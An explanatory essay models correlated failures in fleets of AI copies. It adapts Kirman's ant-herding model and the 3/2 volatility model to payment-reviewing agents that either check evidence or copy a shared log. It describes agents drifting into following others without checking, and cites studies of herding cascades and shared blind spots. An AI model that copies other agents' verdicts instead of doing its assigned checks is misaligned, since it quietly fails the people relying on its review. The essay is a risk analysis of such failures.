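# Estimating the risk of correlated failures among copies of one AI model with herding and the 3/2 volatility model

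## Independent failures, herding and volatility that changes over time

Herding models describe agents who copy one another. Economists use them to explain why traders sometimes buy or sell in crowds, and in one limit such a model becomes the 3/2 stochastic volatility model, a formula for how the size of a stock market's price swings changes over time. Herding may also matter for fleets, which are sets of many deployed copies of one AI model that do similar work at the same time. Fleets are cheap to build because software is easy to copy, so a developer can spread the vast cost of training over millions of instances, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. If the link between herding and volatility carries over from traders to fleets, it offers a way to estimate how often many copies will fail together, which is hard to learn from experience because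 the worst cases are rare.

### Why independence makes a large fleet look safe

In this example with invented rates, a bank uses 1,000 copies of one model to review payments. In each round, every copy judges one payment, and each copy gets 1% of its payments wrong. If the failures are independent, an error by one copy doesn't change the chance of an error by any other. The number of errors per round then averages 10, and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. Nearly all rounds have between 4 and 16 errors.

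For N copies with failure rate p, the share of copies that fail in a round has the standard deviation

√(p(1 − p)/N),

which shrinks as one over the square root of N. Ten copies give a spread of 3.1 percentage points around the 1% average, 1,000 copies give 0.31 points, and 100,000 copies give 0.03. Single errors go on happening, but in a big fleet they add up to a steady trickle that the bank can budget for.

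Large joint failures, on this assumption, practically never occur. The binomial distribution, which counts how many of a set of independent trials come out one way, gives the chance that 50 or more copies fail in the same round:

P(X ≥ 50) = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(1000 − k), summed over k from 50 to 1,000, ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻²⁰.

Here C(1000, k) is the number of ways to pick the k copies that fail. The term for exactly 50 failures contributes 6.8 × 10⁻²⁰ to the total, and each later term is less than a fifth of the one before. At one round per second, the bank would wait about 380 billion years for such a round.

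Failures can also share a cause. If a new fraud pattern reaches the whole fleet at once in one round in 1,000, and each copy then fails with probability one half, a failure rate of 0.951% in all other rounds keeps the overall average at 1%. An auditor who measured each copy's error rate separately would notice no difference from independent failures. Yet 50 or more copies would fail together once in 1,000 rounds, roughly 10¹⁶ times as often as if their failures were independent.

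The pairwise correlation between the errors of two copies, which runs from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for identical errors, is only 0.024 in this altered example. That is enough to change the arithmetic of averages. With pairwise correlation ρ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the failing share becomes

p(1 − p) × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ].

Only the first term in the brackets vanishes as the fleet grows. In the example, the spread is 1.6 percentage points instead of 0.31, so 1,000 copies average out about as well as 40 independent ones would.

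Even the corrected spread is a poor guide to the chance of a very bad round. Under a bell curve with a spread of 1.6 points, a round with 450 failures would be about 28 standard deviations above the average and would practically never happen, but the example produces one every 1,000 rounds. The average failure rate and the correlation together therefore do not determine the chance of such a round. Estimating it requires modeling the far end of the distribution directly, which people in finance have a long history of getting wrong.

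### Fat tails and changing volatility

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme values are much more common than a bell curve of the same spread would allow. In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, attributed losses at one of the bank's funds to moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that, under a bell curve, a daily loss of five standard deviations should occur about once in 13,900 years of trading and one of 25 standard deviations once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, so it is sensible to conclude that the bell curve was the wrong model.

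Many fat tails follow a power law, at least approximately, meaning that the chance of exceeding a size x falls as x to the power minus n, where n is the tail index. With a tail index of 3, a fivefold increase in size divides the chance by 125. If a day of five standard deviations came once in 1,000 trading days (an invented figure), a day of 25 would come once in 125,000, or about every 500 years, which is rare but imaginable. Even this modest example moves the decimal point in the event's probability by more than 130 places from where a normal distribution would put it. Dowd and colleagues reject fat tails as an excuse for Goldman because moving the decimal point by a hundred places would still leave the event too unlikely to expect, but that argument fails against a power law.

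A smaller tail index means more extreme events, and at 2 or below the variance is infinite. For market returns, which are relative price changes, the mathematician Rama Cont put the index between two and five in most data sets. *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2023) quotes this range, retests Cont's eleven regularities on thirty large US stocks and finds support for eight, so his list is only a guide. Wagner gives a narrower range of 3 to 4 in *Application of Zhangs Square Root Law and Herding to Financial Markets*. Unlike market returns, the number of failures in a fleet has a fixed maximum, such as 1,000 in a fleet of 1,000 copies, so it cannot follow a power law indefinitely. The resulting losses might follow one over a wide range.

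Volatility is the typical size of fluctuations at a given time. In markets it changes slowly enough that large moves tend to follow large moves, in either direction, a pattern called volatility clustering. The direction of the next price move is close to unpredictable, but its size is partly predictable. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues cite measurements by Cont and others on futures contracts for the S&P 500, the index of large US companies. The sizes of five-minute moves had a correlation above 0.1 with the sizes of the moves just before them, and the correlation stayed positive over at least 100 intervals, more than eight hours of trading. In a fleet with clustered failures, a round with 40 errors would be a warning that the next few rounds may also have many errors. *World Model Science* (2026) reports a similar pattern within single AI agents. On long tasks in a retail benchmark, an agent's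 errors bunched together in time more than independent errors would. This result doesn't show whether many copies have their bad spells at the same time.

A stochastic volatility model produces both fat tails and clusters by letting the size of fluctuations change at random. In the form Wagner describes, each return is a random draw from a fixed distribution, multiplied by a volatility factor that follows its own random process. Suppose a market is calm on 90% of days and stormy on the other 10%, and returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1% on calm days and 5% on stormy ones. A rise of more than 10% then happens about once in 440 days, nearly always on a stormy day. A single bell curve with the same overall spread would produce such a rise once in 34 million days. The market has a fat tail even if each day is calm or stormy regardless of the day before, but it also has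 clusters if storms last for weeks.

Studies of real markets provide direct evidence that changing volatility accounts for much of the fat tail in returns, though how much it explains depends on how well the volatility is measured. One study that Ratliff-Crain and colleagues review divided the daily returns of thirty large US stocks by the volatility observed within each day, and the resulting tails were nearly as thin as a bell curve's. Another study corrected five-minute exchange rate returns only for the average daily pattern of volatility. Kurtosis, a measure of tail weight, fell from 21.5 to 15.8, so most of the fatness remained.

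The 3/2 model is one of several stochastic volatility models used to describe prices. In it, the random shocks to the variance grow as the variance to the power 3/2. When the variance is four times as high, the shocks are eight times as large, so high volatility can drive itself higher for a while. Wagner complains that modellers tend to choose the parameters of such models for mathematical convenience, and that the parameters' relation to the market stays obscure. He derived a version of the 3/2 model from Kirman's herding model, in which agents switch between two states spontaneously or because agents in the other state recruit them. The parameters then become rates of spontaneous switching and recruitment.

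The result is attractive for AI because a developer can measure in ordinary tests how readily a copy adopts the verdicts of other copies. If the mathematics carried over, the developer could use those measurements to estimate the risk of rare joint failures without waiting for one.

### Copying, shared weights and shared inputs

Copies of a model can fail together for several reasons. Kirman's model describes only one of them, herding, in which an agent becomes more likely to adopt a behaviour as more other agents show it. In the payment example, a copy that judges a case from its own evidence is checking, and a copy that adopts verdicts recorded by other copies is following. Herding needs a channel, such as a shared log of verdicts, and it takes time because influence passes from copy to copy. Language models are susceptible to herding. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding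 and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that agents shown running totals of earlier recommendations converged on the same songs.

Copies of a model can fail together even if they don't communicate, because they share the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, and so have the same blind spots. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give a hypothetical case close to the payment example. A bank detects fraud with five specialised agents, all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model misreads, all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because the agents agree. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports measurements that support this. Two agents on the same model both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the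 14.6% expected if their failures were independent.

Even different models can fail together when they share inputs. A corrupted customer database misleads every system that reads it, and some cases are hard for all models. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found that AI-written versions of a program tended to fail on the same inputs, across different coding agents and programming languages.

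The effect of shared weights also depends on the inputs. If a thousand identical copies judge a thousand unrelated payments from an unchanging stream, their errors are as independent as the payments. A shared blind spot causes a joint failure only when many copies encounter it at once, either because they all receive the same case or because the stream has changed. Shared weights and shared inputs are both common causes, which can make agents fail together without the agents influencing one another. Common causes are not always harmful. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices stayed closer to fair value as language-model agents replaced traders who acted at random, because the agents shared accurate information and agreed on it.

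When 300 copies of a model approve the same kind of fraudulent payment on the same morning, an outside observer may not be able to tell whether they copied one another or failed from a common cause. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn of "herding effects" when firms deploy agents with overlapping training data and similar base models. They describe agents that converge without collaborating, which is a common cause rather than recruitment. Reid and colleagues distinguish the two, using "conformity bias" for agents that influence each other and "monoculture collapse" for failures that stem from similar models. The distinction is essential here because a formula derived from recruitment does not apply to a fleet whose copies never see one another's verdicts.

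### From a qualitative warning to an estimate

Concern about correlated failure in AI is well established but mostly qualitative. Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, list "homogeneity and correlated failures" among the dangers of networks of agents. They argue that only well-funded developers can train the most capable models, so many agents will probably run on a few similar models and share failure modes, security holes and biases. Overlapping training data and training on other models' output add to the problem. They concede in a footnote that newcomers had recently produced strong models more cheaply, which weakens the premise about cost. This matters little for the risk within a single fleet, because its copies are identical however many developers there are.

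Hammond and colleagues picture a few models as hubs to which many agents connect. The links run between agent and model, so this is again a common cause. Elsewhere they warn that minor faults which are tolerable in one agent could compound through feedback between agents, which is closer to herding. They recommend using a mix of underlying models, monitoring for correlated behaviour and releasing updates gradually. They do not estimate how often to expect 50 copies in 1,000 to fail at once, or how much a given remedy would reduce that frequency.

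Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers, come closest to a calculation in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They apply the mathematics of financial tail risk to fleets of agents that share a base model. They include sudden shocks that hit all agents, and they use Hawkes processes, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In their model, enlarging the fleet cannot reduce the expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, below a certain floor. They also let agents defer to one another. If deference rises under stress, the agents move together even without a shared model or an outside shock, and using a mix of models does not prevent this. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their parameters are illustrative, and they leave calibration to real deployments as the central open problem.

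They use jumps and self-exciting events, not the 3/2 model. Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no published application of the 3/2 model to AI agents. Applying it to fleets is therefore still a proposal. The derivation is sound for financial markets, but no evidence yet supports using the model for AI agents. Testing it would involve writing the herding rule for the payment reviewers, deriving the volatility from that rule, computing the tail, and then checking which assumptions real agents satisfy.

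## Writing the herding rule for a fleet of AI copies

### The ant puzzle

*From the analysis of individual mechanisms to the models of global behaviour*, a study of the pavement ant, describes colonies with two food sources of the same size and quality at the same distance from the nest. Each colony picked one source at random and exploited it much more than the other. The entomologists Pasteels and Deneubourg found that after a while most of the ants may switch to the neglected source, although neither source has changed. According to Kononovicius and Gontis (2011), in *Agent based reasoning for the non-linear stochastic models of long-range memory*, such switches occur in colonies of tens to millions of ants.

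The economist Alan Kirman noticed a similar pattern in people choosing between restaurants and suspected that it also occurs among traders. He discussed the parallel in a working paper, *On ants and markets* (1988), and published the model in *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment* (1993). In the model, an ant that meets another may recruit it to its own food source, and occasionally an ant switches sources unprompted, but no ant compares the two sources.

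Most economic models look for the equilibrium in which a market will settle, so they need a large outside shock to explain a sudden change. Kirman instead explained herding in financial markets, and its reversals, as the result of one random process. The equilibrium of this process is not a single mix of strategies but a probability distribution that describes how much time the crowd spends in each possible mix. *Schrödinger's ants* (Moran, Fosset and colleagues, 2020) points out that the system may stay near one extreme for a long time but eventually revisits every state. *Agent-based Versus Macroscopic Modeling of Competition and Business Processes* (Kononovicius, Gontis and Daniunas, 2012) applies this to bubbles and crashes, in which traders can crowd into a strategy and then abandon it while the quality of the stock stays the same.

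If a fleet of payment reviewers behaved this way, it could drift into a state where almost no copy checks anything, without any trigger such as a faulty update or a new type of fraud.

### The switching rates

Each copy in the payment example is either checking or following, and it switches at these rates:

checking to following: a1 + b × (number following)

following to checking: a2 + b × (number checking)

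A rate of 0.01 per day means a copy has roughly a 1% chance of switching in a given day. The spontaneous rate a1 covers copies that start to rely on the log on their own, perhaps because it is quicker, and a2 covers followers that start judging for themselves, perhaps after an odd payment. The herding rate b is the rate at which one copy recruits one other copy. Kirman gave both directions the same spontaneous rate, which suits ants with identical food sources. *Estimation of Agent-Based Models* (Alfarano, Wagner and Lux, 2004) lets a1 and a2 differ, which suits reviewers better because adopting an existing verdict takes less work than forming one independently.

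The model breaks down without the spontaneous rates. If copies could switch only by being recruited, the whole fleet would eventually end up in one state and stay there, because no copy would be left in the other state to recruit them back. Alfi, Cristelli and colleagues (2008), in *Minimal Agent Based Model for Financial Markets I*, mention that Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi prevented this another way in their own market model, by never letting either group fall below four agents.

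The running example has 1,000 copies and uses three invented rates: b = 0.00025 per day, a1 = 0.0095 per day and a2 = 0.0005 per day. These give a1/b = 38 and a2/b = 2. The first ratio was chosen to be large because Wagner obtains the 3/2 model in the limit of large a1/b.

Suppose that 950 copies are following and 50 are checking. A checker then switches at a rate of 0.0095 + 0.00025 × 950 = 0.247 per day, so it keeps checking for about four days. A follower switches at a rate of 0.0005 + 0.00025 × 50 = 0.013 per day, or about once in 77 days. Recruitment causes 96% of all these switches, yet it doesn't move the balance on average. Followers recruit 50 × 950 × 0.00025 ≈ 11.9 checkers a day, and checkers recruit exactly as many followers. The spontaneous switches set the balance, with about 0.48 copies a day going each way. In the long run the average share following is therefore

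p = a1/(a1 + a2) = 95%,

and 5% of copies check.

The spontaneous rates also determine how quickly the fleet returns to its average. Because recruitment cancels out, the expected gap between the current share and the long-run share shrinks at the rate a1 + a2. The relaxation time, after which about 37% of the gap remains, is 1/(a1 + a2), or 100 days here. Moran and colleagues solved the symmetric model exactly and found that the time an ant colony takes to switch between food sources also depends only on the spontaneous rate. Making the copies less imitative would change the size of the swings in the share of checkers, but not the average share or the relaxation time.

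### The long-run distribution

The size of the swings follows from a bookkeeping argument. Let n be the number of copies following. Each switch changes n by one, so the fleet can't pass from n to n + 1 a second time without first coming back. Over a long period the two crossings are equally frequent, a condition known as detailed balance. If P(n) is the share of time the fleet spends with n followers, then

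P(n) × (N − n)(a1 + bn) = P(n + 1) × (n + 1)(a2 + b(N − n − 1)).

The left side is the frequency of steps up: there are N − n checkers, and each switches at the rate a1 + bn. The right side is the frequency of steps back down. Dividing by b and rearranging gives the ratio between neighbouring probabilities:

P(n + 1)/P(n) = [(N − n)/(n + 1)] × [(a1/b + n)/(a2/b + N − n − 1)].

Multiplying these ratios together from n = 0 upwards, and scaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives

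P(n) = C(N, n) × B(n + a1/b, N − n + a2/b) / B(a1/b, a2/b),

where C(N, n) counts the ways to choose the n followers and B is the beta function, a standard integral. This is the beta-binomial distribution. The rates enter only through the ratios a1/b and a2/b, so doubling all three makes the fleet change faster but leaves the distribution as it was.

The number of followers in the running example has exactly the same distribution as the number of "follow" balls in 1,000 random draws from an urn. The urn starts with 38 balls marked "follow" and 2 marked "check", and each ball drawn goes back with a new ball of the same kind. Early draws change the odds for later ones, so the count varies much more than it would over 1,000 independent draws.

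*Information cascade, Kirman's ant colony model, and kinetic Ising model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2014) derives the beta-binomial from a voting model. Voters act one after another and see only the latest r votes. Some decide independently, and the rest vote for each candidate with a probability equal to its share of the visible votes. The mix of those r votes then behaves like Kirman's ant colony. This helps in applying the model to software, since a log that displays the latest verdicts is easier to picture than reviewers who meet in pairs.

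In a large fleet, the share following, z = n/N, has approximately a beta distribution, Beta(a1/b, a2/b), with density proportional to

z^(a1/b − 1) × (1 − z)^(a2/b − 1).

The fleet need not be very large. Kononovicius and colleagues simulated 100 agents and found that the large-population equations already matched them.

### Hump-shaped and U-shaped fleets

If a1/b and a2/b are both above 1, the density has a single hump, and the fleet fluctuates around a mixed state. If both are below 1, the density is U-shaped, so nearly all copies do the same thing most of the time, and the fleet occasionally switches to the other behavior. If one ratio is above 1 and the other below, the density rises or falls across the whole range. In Kirman's symmetric case, the density is flat when both ratios equal 1.

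The threshold comes from the balance between gaining a first checker and losing the only one. A fleet with no checkers gains one at the rate N × a2, and a fleet with one checker loses it at the rate a1 + b(N − 1). In a large fleet, having no checkers is therefore about b/a2 times as common as having one. If b is larger than a2, having no checkers is more common, and the density rises as the number of checkers approaches zero.

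Crowding depends on the ratio of recruitment to spontaneous switching, so it doesn't require persuasive agents. Moran and colleagues note that weak recruitment is enough if spontaneous switching is even weaker. One ant that goes exploring on its own can then set off an avalanche in which the whole colony follows.

The running example has ratios of 38 and 2, so its density is hump-shaped but lopsided. The most likely share of checkers is about 2.6%, roughly half the average. If the copies were a hundred times as imitative, with b = 0.025 per day and the spontaneous rates unchanged, the ratios would fall to 0.38 and 0.02 and the density would become U-shaped. On average 5% of copies would still check, so a dashboard that reported only the long-run average would show no difference between the two fleets. But 83% of the time no copy would check, and the rest of the time an average of 29% would.

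### The correlation between two copies

The pairwise correlation has a short formula, which is easiest to derive by rewriting the rule. Kazakevicius, Kononovicius and colleagues (2021) observe in *Understanding the nature of the long-range memory phenomenon in socioeconomic systems* that Kirman's model is essentially equivalent to the voter model of statistical physics. In the voter form, each copy adopts the current state of each other copy at the rate b. It also resets to following at the rate a1 and to checking at the rate a2, whatever its current state. Many of these events change nothing, as when a follower imitates another follower. Those that change a copy's state occur at the rates given above.

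Now pick two copies and trace their present states back in time. Each state came either from a reset or from another copy, whose state can be traced back in turn. Going backwards, one of two things happens first. Either the two lines of descent meet, because one copy imitated the other, which occurs at the rate 2b. Or one of the lines ends in a reset, which occurs at the rate 2(a1 + a2). If they meet, the two copies are in the same state for certain. If a reset comes first, their states are independent. The correlation is the probability that the lines meet first:

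ρ = b/(a1 + a2 + b).

In the running example this is 0.00025/0.01025, or 1/41. The beta distribution gives the same answer. Hisakado and Mori write the relation as 1/(α + β + 1), where α and β are the distribution's two parameters.

A correlation of 1/41, about 0.024, does not by itself show why errors are correlated. The payment reviewers that shared a blind spot for a new fraud pattern had the same correlation between their errors, to two significant figures, although they never saw one another's verdicts.

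The correlation is also a poor measure of how much the copies imitate each other. In the voter form, a copy in the running example imitates other copies at a total rate of about 0.25 per day and resets at a rate of 0.01 per day, so 96% of its updates are imitation. In Hisakado and Mori's voting model, 96% of voters must likewise be herders to produce a correlation of 1/41 when the latest 1,000 votes are visible. The example therefore assumes very imitative copies, even though a pair of them would look almost independent in a test.

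Short tests make this worse. Suppose the bank starts a new fleet and sets each copy's state independently, at the long-run odds. The lines of descent then have only the time since the start in which to meet, and after t days the correlation is

ρ × (1 − e^(−2(a1 + a2 + b)t)).

It builds up on a time scale of about 49 days and reaches only 13% of its final value after a week. Moran and colleagues found the same time scale for a colony that starts evenly split between sources and has not yet crowded onto one. A fleet that gets a new model every month would never come close to its long-run distribution, so the figures below would overstate its swings.

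### How often almost no copy checks

The earlier formula for the variance of the failing share, p(1 − p) × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ], also applies to the share of copies that are checking. In the running example, the standard deviation of that share is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 0.69 for independent copies, so the share for 1,000 copies varies as much as it would for about 39 independent ones.

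The spread understates the difference in the tail. Because both ratios are whole numbers, the chance that nine or fewer of 1,000 copies check (under 1%) can be calculated exactly by hand. It equals the chance of finding at least two marked cards among the first 11 of a shuffled deck of 1,039 cards, 39 of them marked, which is 6.1%. The beta approximation gives 5.8%. In the comparison case, b is zero and the spontaneous rates are unchanged, so the number of checkers is binomial.

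| | With copying (b = 0.00025 per day) | Without copying (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share checking | 5% | 5% |
| Relaxation time | 100 days | 100 days |
| Standard deviation of the share | 3.5 points | 0.69 points |
| Share of time with fewer than 10 checkers | 6.1% | 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Share of time with no checkers | 0.14% | 5.3 × 10⁻²³ |

With copying, the fleet has fewer than ten checkers on about 22 days in an average year. A bank that looked once a day would see this about once in five billion years if the copying were removed. The 22 days tend to cluster because the number of checkers on one day has a correlation of one half with the number 69 days later. One year may have no such days, and the next may have months of them.

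A day with nine checkers may do no harm, because the followers will be right if the log happens to be right. The herding rule describes only how many copies look at the evidence, so calculating the size of an error also requires a loss rule. The ratio of followers to checkers, which leads to the 3/2 model, is 19 on an average day and at least 110 on a day with nine checkers or fewer.

### What the rule assumes

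The rule's assumption that each copy is in one of two states is mostly a harmless simplification for a fleet, though some of its other assumptions could easily be false. A real copy might skim the log and then check half the evidence, but an analyst can choose a cutoff and count the copies in each state.

Equal recruitment in both directions is a much stronger assumption. Alfarano and colleagues remark that b has to be the same both ways, since otherwise the distribution becomes trivial. Suppose followers in the running example are 10% better at recruiting than checkers. At 950 followers and 50 checkers, recruitment then moves a net 1.2 copies a day into following, more than twice the number that start checking spontaneously. The average share of checkers would fall from 5% to nearly zero. It's hard to see why influences as different as a record of verdicts and a careful colleague's example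 would be so closely matched in AI agents.

The rule also lets every copy see every other copy. Recruitment depends on the number of copies in the other state, so doubling the fleet while keeping the same share in each state doubles the rate at which each copy is recruited. *Control of the socio-economic systems using herding interactions* (2013) contrasts this with a version in which each agent interacts with a fixed number of others. *Order book model with herd behavior exhibiting long-range memory* (2018) separates recruitment by number from recruitment by fraction, and traces the fraction to Kirman's own paper. A copy that reads the last 20 entries of a log, however many copies write to it, fits the fixed-number version better. The two versions behave alike at any one fleet size, but as the fleet grows, the random swings die out only in the fixed-number version.

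Recruitment under this rule is linear in the number of followers, so twice as many followers recruit twice as fast. People don't quite behave like this. In Hisakado and Mori's experiments, human voters fell between herders who copy in proportion to the visible votes and herders who join the majority. In *The trail less traveled*, a study of foraging ant colonies, crowding onto one trail grew as recruitment went from linear to strongly non-linear. If AI copies lean towards the majority, the linear rule will probably understate how often they all end up doing the same thing.

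Finally, the herding rule assumes that copies have no memory. A copy's chance of switching depends only on the present mix, not on how long it has been following or what happened the last time it did. Kononovicius and colleagues call this assumption crucial because it makes the population a Markov process, one whose future depends only on its current state. The assumption is hard to apply to AI agents because it is unclear what counts as a copy's state. A copy that keeps notes from one payment to the next has a memory that may well affect when it switches. A copy that starts every payment with an empty context has no such memory, but it has no lasting state either. It decides afresh each time whether to check, and only the log persists. Hisakado and Mori's voters, who vote once and leave, are a better model for such a fleet, with the number of visible verdicts taking the place of the number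 of copies.

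## Deriving the 3/2 volatility model from the herding rule

Wagner's 2005 derivation of the volatility model from the herding rule is about a stock market. Its fundamentalists, who trade on what they think a share is worth, correspond to checking copies, and its noise traders, who follow moods and fashions, correspond to following copies. The derivation requires a limit in which fundamentalists are rare and an assumption about how the size of price moves depends on their number.

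Noise traders make up nearly all of this market, and prices become turbulent when the few fundamentalists disappear. Wagner contrasts this with the earlier market model by Lux and Marchesi, in which fundamentalists dominate and turbulence starts when the share of chartists, who trade on price patterns, rises above 30%.

### From switching rates to a square-root process

Let x be the share of copies that are checking. In a large fleet, x behaves almost like a diffusion, a process that combines a steady drift with continuous random noise. Alfarano and colleagues derived the equation for the share of noise traders. Rewritten for the share of checkers, it is

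dx = [a2 − (a1 + a2)x] dt + √(2b·x(1 − x)) dW,

where dt is a short time step and dW is a random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and variance dt. The drift comes only from spontaneous switches, and the noise comes from recruitment. With 50 checkers in the running example, about 12 recruitments a day happen in each direction, and the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 4.9 copies. The noise term gives the same figure.

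Wagner then lets a1/b grow large while a2/b stays fixed. The share of checkers shrinks towards zero in this limit, so he works with a magnified version of it:

u = (a1/b) × x.

In the running example u is 38x, so 50 checkers give u = 1.9. Substituting x = (b/a1)u and dropping the terms that become negligible when a1/b is large leaves

du = a1(a2/b − u) dt + √(2·a1·u) dW.

This is called a square-root process because its noise grows as the square root of u. The noise therefore fades as u approaches zero, while the drift pulls u towards a2/b at the rate a1.

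The approximation introduces only small errors in the running example. It gives an average share of checkers of 5.3% instead of 5% and a relaxation time of 105 days instead of 100. Under the approximation, the fleet has fewer than ten checkers 5.6% of the time, while the exact figure is 6.1%.

Wagner justifies the limit by citing earlier fits to market data, in which a1 was usually much larger than a2, and the need for few parameters, since daily returns aren't enough to estimate more than about three. The rates don't support his further interpretation that herding affects fundamentalists much less than noise traders, because at the average mix, recruitment causes the same proportion of switches in both groups (96% in the running example). The limit requires only that a1 is much larger than both b and a2, so that checkers are rare nearly all the time.

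### Wagner's change of clock

Wagner's published equation has b where the one above has a1. He distinguishes the microscopic time in which agents change their minds from the time in which an observer records returns, and he sets the observer's time equal to a1/b times the microscopic time. The process then becomes

du = b(a2/b − u) dt + √(2b·u) dW.

Only the units have changed. In the running example, one day is 38 units of the new time, and the relaxation time 1/b is 4,000 units, which is still 105 days.

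Wagner's equations can be read in ordinary time by replacing b with a1 wherever b stands outside the ratio a2/b. Without this change, an analyst who measured b = 0.00025 per day in a real fleet and put it into Wagner's equation with time still in days would wrongly get a relaxation time of 4,000 days, or about 11 years. For the same reason, the b that Wagner estimates from share prices is a relaxation rate, and it doesn't measure how quickly one trader recruits another.

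### The 3/2 equation

We next define y = 1/u, which is large when few agents check. In ordinary calculus, the change in y is the slope of 1/u times the change in u. For random paths, Itô's rule adds a correction equal to half the second derivative of 1/u times the square of the noise coefficient, because the squares of many small random steps add up instead of vanishing.

Suppose u starts at 1 and is equally likely to move to 0.5 or 1.5. Its average stays at 1, but y moves to 2 or 0.67, so the average of y rises from 1 to 1.33. The correction accounts for this rise.

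The first derivative of 1/u is −y², the second is 2y³, and the squared noise coefficient is 2b/y. Itô's rule therefore gives

dy = −y² × b(a2/b − 1/y) dt + ½ × 2y³ × (2b/y) dt + y² × √(2b/y) dW.

The minus sign on the noise has gone because dW is as likely to be positive as negative. Collecting terms produces the 3/2 equation:

dy = b·y[1 + (2 − a2/b)·y] dt + √(2b·y³) dW.

The drift has two terms. The term b·y comes from checkers who spontaneously become followers, and it makes the variance grow at a constant percentage rate. The term proportional to y² combines the effect of followers who spontaneously start checking, which lowers the variance, with the Itô correction, which raises it. If a2/b is above 2, the y² term pulls the variance down with a strength proportional to the variance squared. The noise term contains √(y³), or y^(3/2), which gives the model its name.

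Finance papers write the model with different letters. Zheng and Zeng (2015), in *Pricing timer options and variance derivatives with closed-form partial transform*, use

dV = V(θ − κV) dt + ε·V^(3/2) dW,

where V is the variance, and θ, κ and ε are constants. They stress that the speed of mean reversion is κV, so the variance corrects itself faster when it is higher. If V is proportional to y, comparing the two equations gives a2/b = 2 + 2κ/ε². A 3/2 model fitted to market data therefore implies a value for the herding ratio.

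The same comparison helps interpret a condition that Zheng and Zeng quote for keeping the variance finite. When returns and variance are uncorrelated, as in Wagner's model, the condition amounts to a2/b ≥ 1. Below this threshold, the herding rule makes having no checkers more common than having one. A real fleet can run out of checkers even above the threshold, as the running example does 0.14% of the time. Since 1/u has no finite value then, any practical use of the formula needs to cap it.

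### Why the variance shoots up and falls back

In the running example, random recruitment typically changes the number of checkers by about 10% in a day when there are 50 of them, and by about 22% when there are ten. If the variance is proportional to 1/u, it changes by roughly the same percentages, so the higher the variance, the larger its next rise or fall typically is. The variance doubles when the number of checkers halves, which takes 50 switches starting from 100 checkers but only five starting from ten.

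The recovery is fast because spontaneous switching, which doesn't require existing checkers, alone adds about one checker every two days. The expected number of checkers doubles from five in about 12 days but takes 69 days to fall from 100 to 75. Peaks in the variance are therefore sharp, and calm periods fade slowly.

The drift in the 3/2 equation can hide this. In the running example a2/b is exactly 2, so the y² part is zero and the drift always points upwards, yet the variance doesn't grow forever. Applying Itô's rule to the logarithm of y shows why:

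d(ln y) = b[1 − (a2/b − 1)·y] dt + √(2b·y) dW.

With a²/b = 2, this drift is b(1 − y), which turns negative once y exceeds 1, which happens when fewer than about 26 copies check. The difference comes from compounding. A rise of 20% followed by a fall of 20% leaves a loss of 4%, so strong noise makes a typical path fall even if the expected change at each step is zero.

### The loss rule decides which model results

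So far, y is only the inverse of the magnified share of checkers. Interpreting it as a variance requires a loss rule, which in a market relates the mix of traders to the size of returns. Whether the variance of returns, V, follows the 3/2 model depends on how V relates to u.

| Loss rule | Resulting model | Noise in the variance grows as | Volatility with 10 checkers, relative to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
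| V proportional to u | Square-root (Heston-type) model | V^0.5 | 0.45 times |
| V proportional to 1/u | 3/2 model | V^1.5 | 2.2 times |
| V proportional to 1/u² | 3/2 equation for the volatility instead of the variance | V^1.25 | 5 times |

The Heston model, which Steven Heston published in 1993, is the most popular stochastic volatility model for pricing options. The same crowd with the same switching rates can produce either the Heston model or the 3/2 model. In the Heston-type case, the market is most volatile when many agents check, while in the other two cases it is most volatile when few do. The herding rule does not favor any of these cases.

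### Zhang's square-root law and the linear law

The rule with 1/u² comes from Alfarano and colleagues, who assumed that the price settles at once where supply equals demand. Fundamentalists buy more the further the price falls below what they think the share is worth, and noise traders buy or sell according to a random mood. If there are few fundamentalists, the price has to move a long way before their orders balance those of the noise traders. The gap between the logarithms of the price and the fundamental value is then

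r0 × (nS/nF) × mood,

where nS and nF are the numbers of noise traders and fundamentalists and r0 is a constant. If the mood changes much faster than the mix of traders, returns are proportional to nS/nF as well. This is the linear law. In the running example the ratio is 19 with 50 checkers and 99 with ten. Because nearly everyone is a follower, it is almost proportional to 1/u.

Wagner doubts that prices adjust instantly and that traders accept any price move regardless of how much they dislike risk. He prefers a square-root law, in which returns are proportional to √(nS/nF), or about 1/√u. The variance is then proportional to 1/u, which follows the 3/2 equation.

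The law comes from Zhang's *Toward a Theory of Marginally Efficient Markets*, which tried to explain measurements on futures contracts for the DAX, the main German share index. In these measurements, large orders moved the price much less than in proportion to their size. Zhang assumed, "subject to further evidence", that the time needed to complete an order is proportional to its size. During that time the price follows a random walk, so the distance it typically moves grows as the square root of the time. If the order pushed the price much further than that, speculators would bet on the price returning and so limit the move. An order four times as large therefore moves the price only twice as far.

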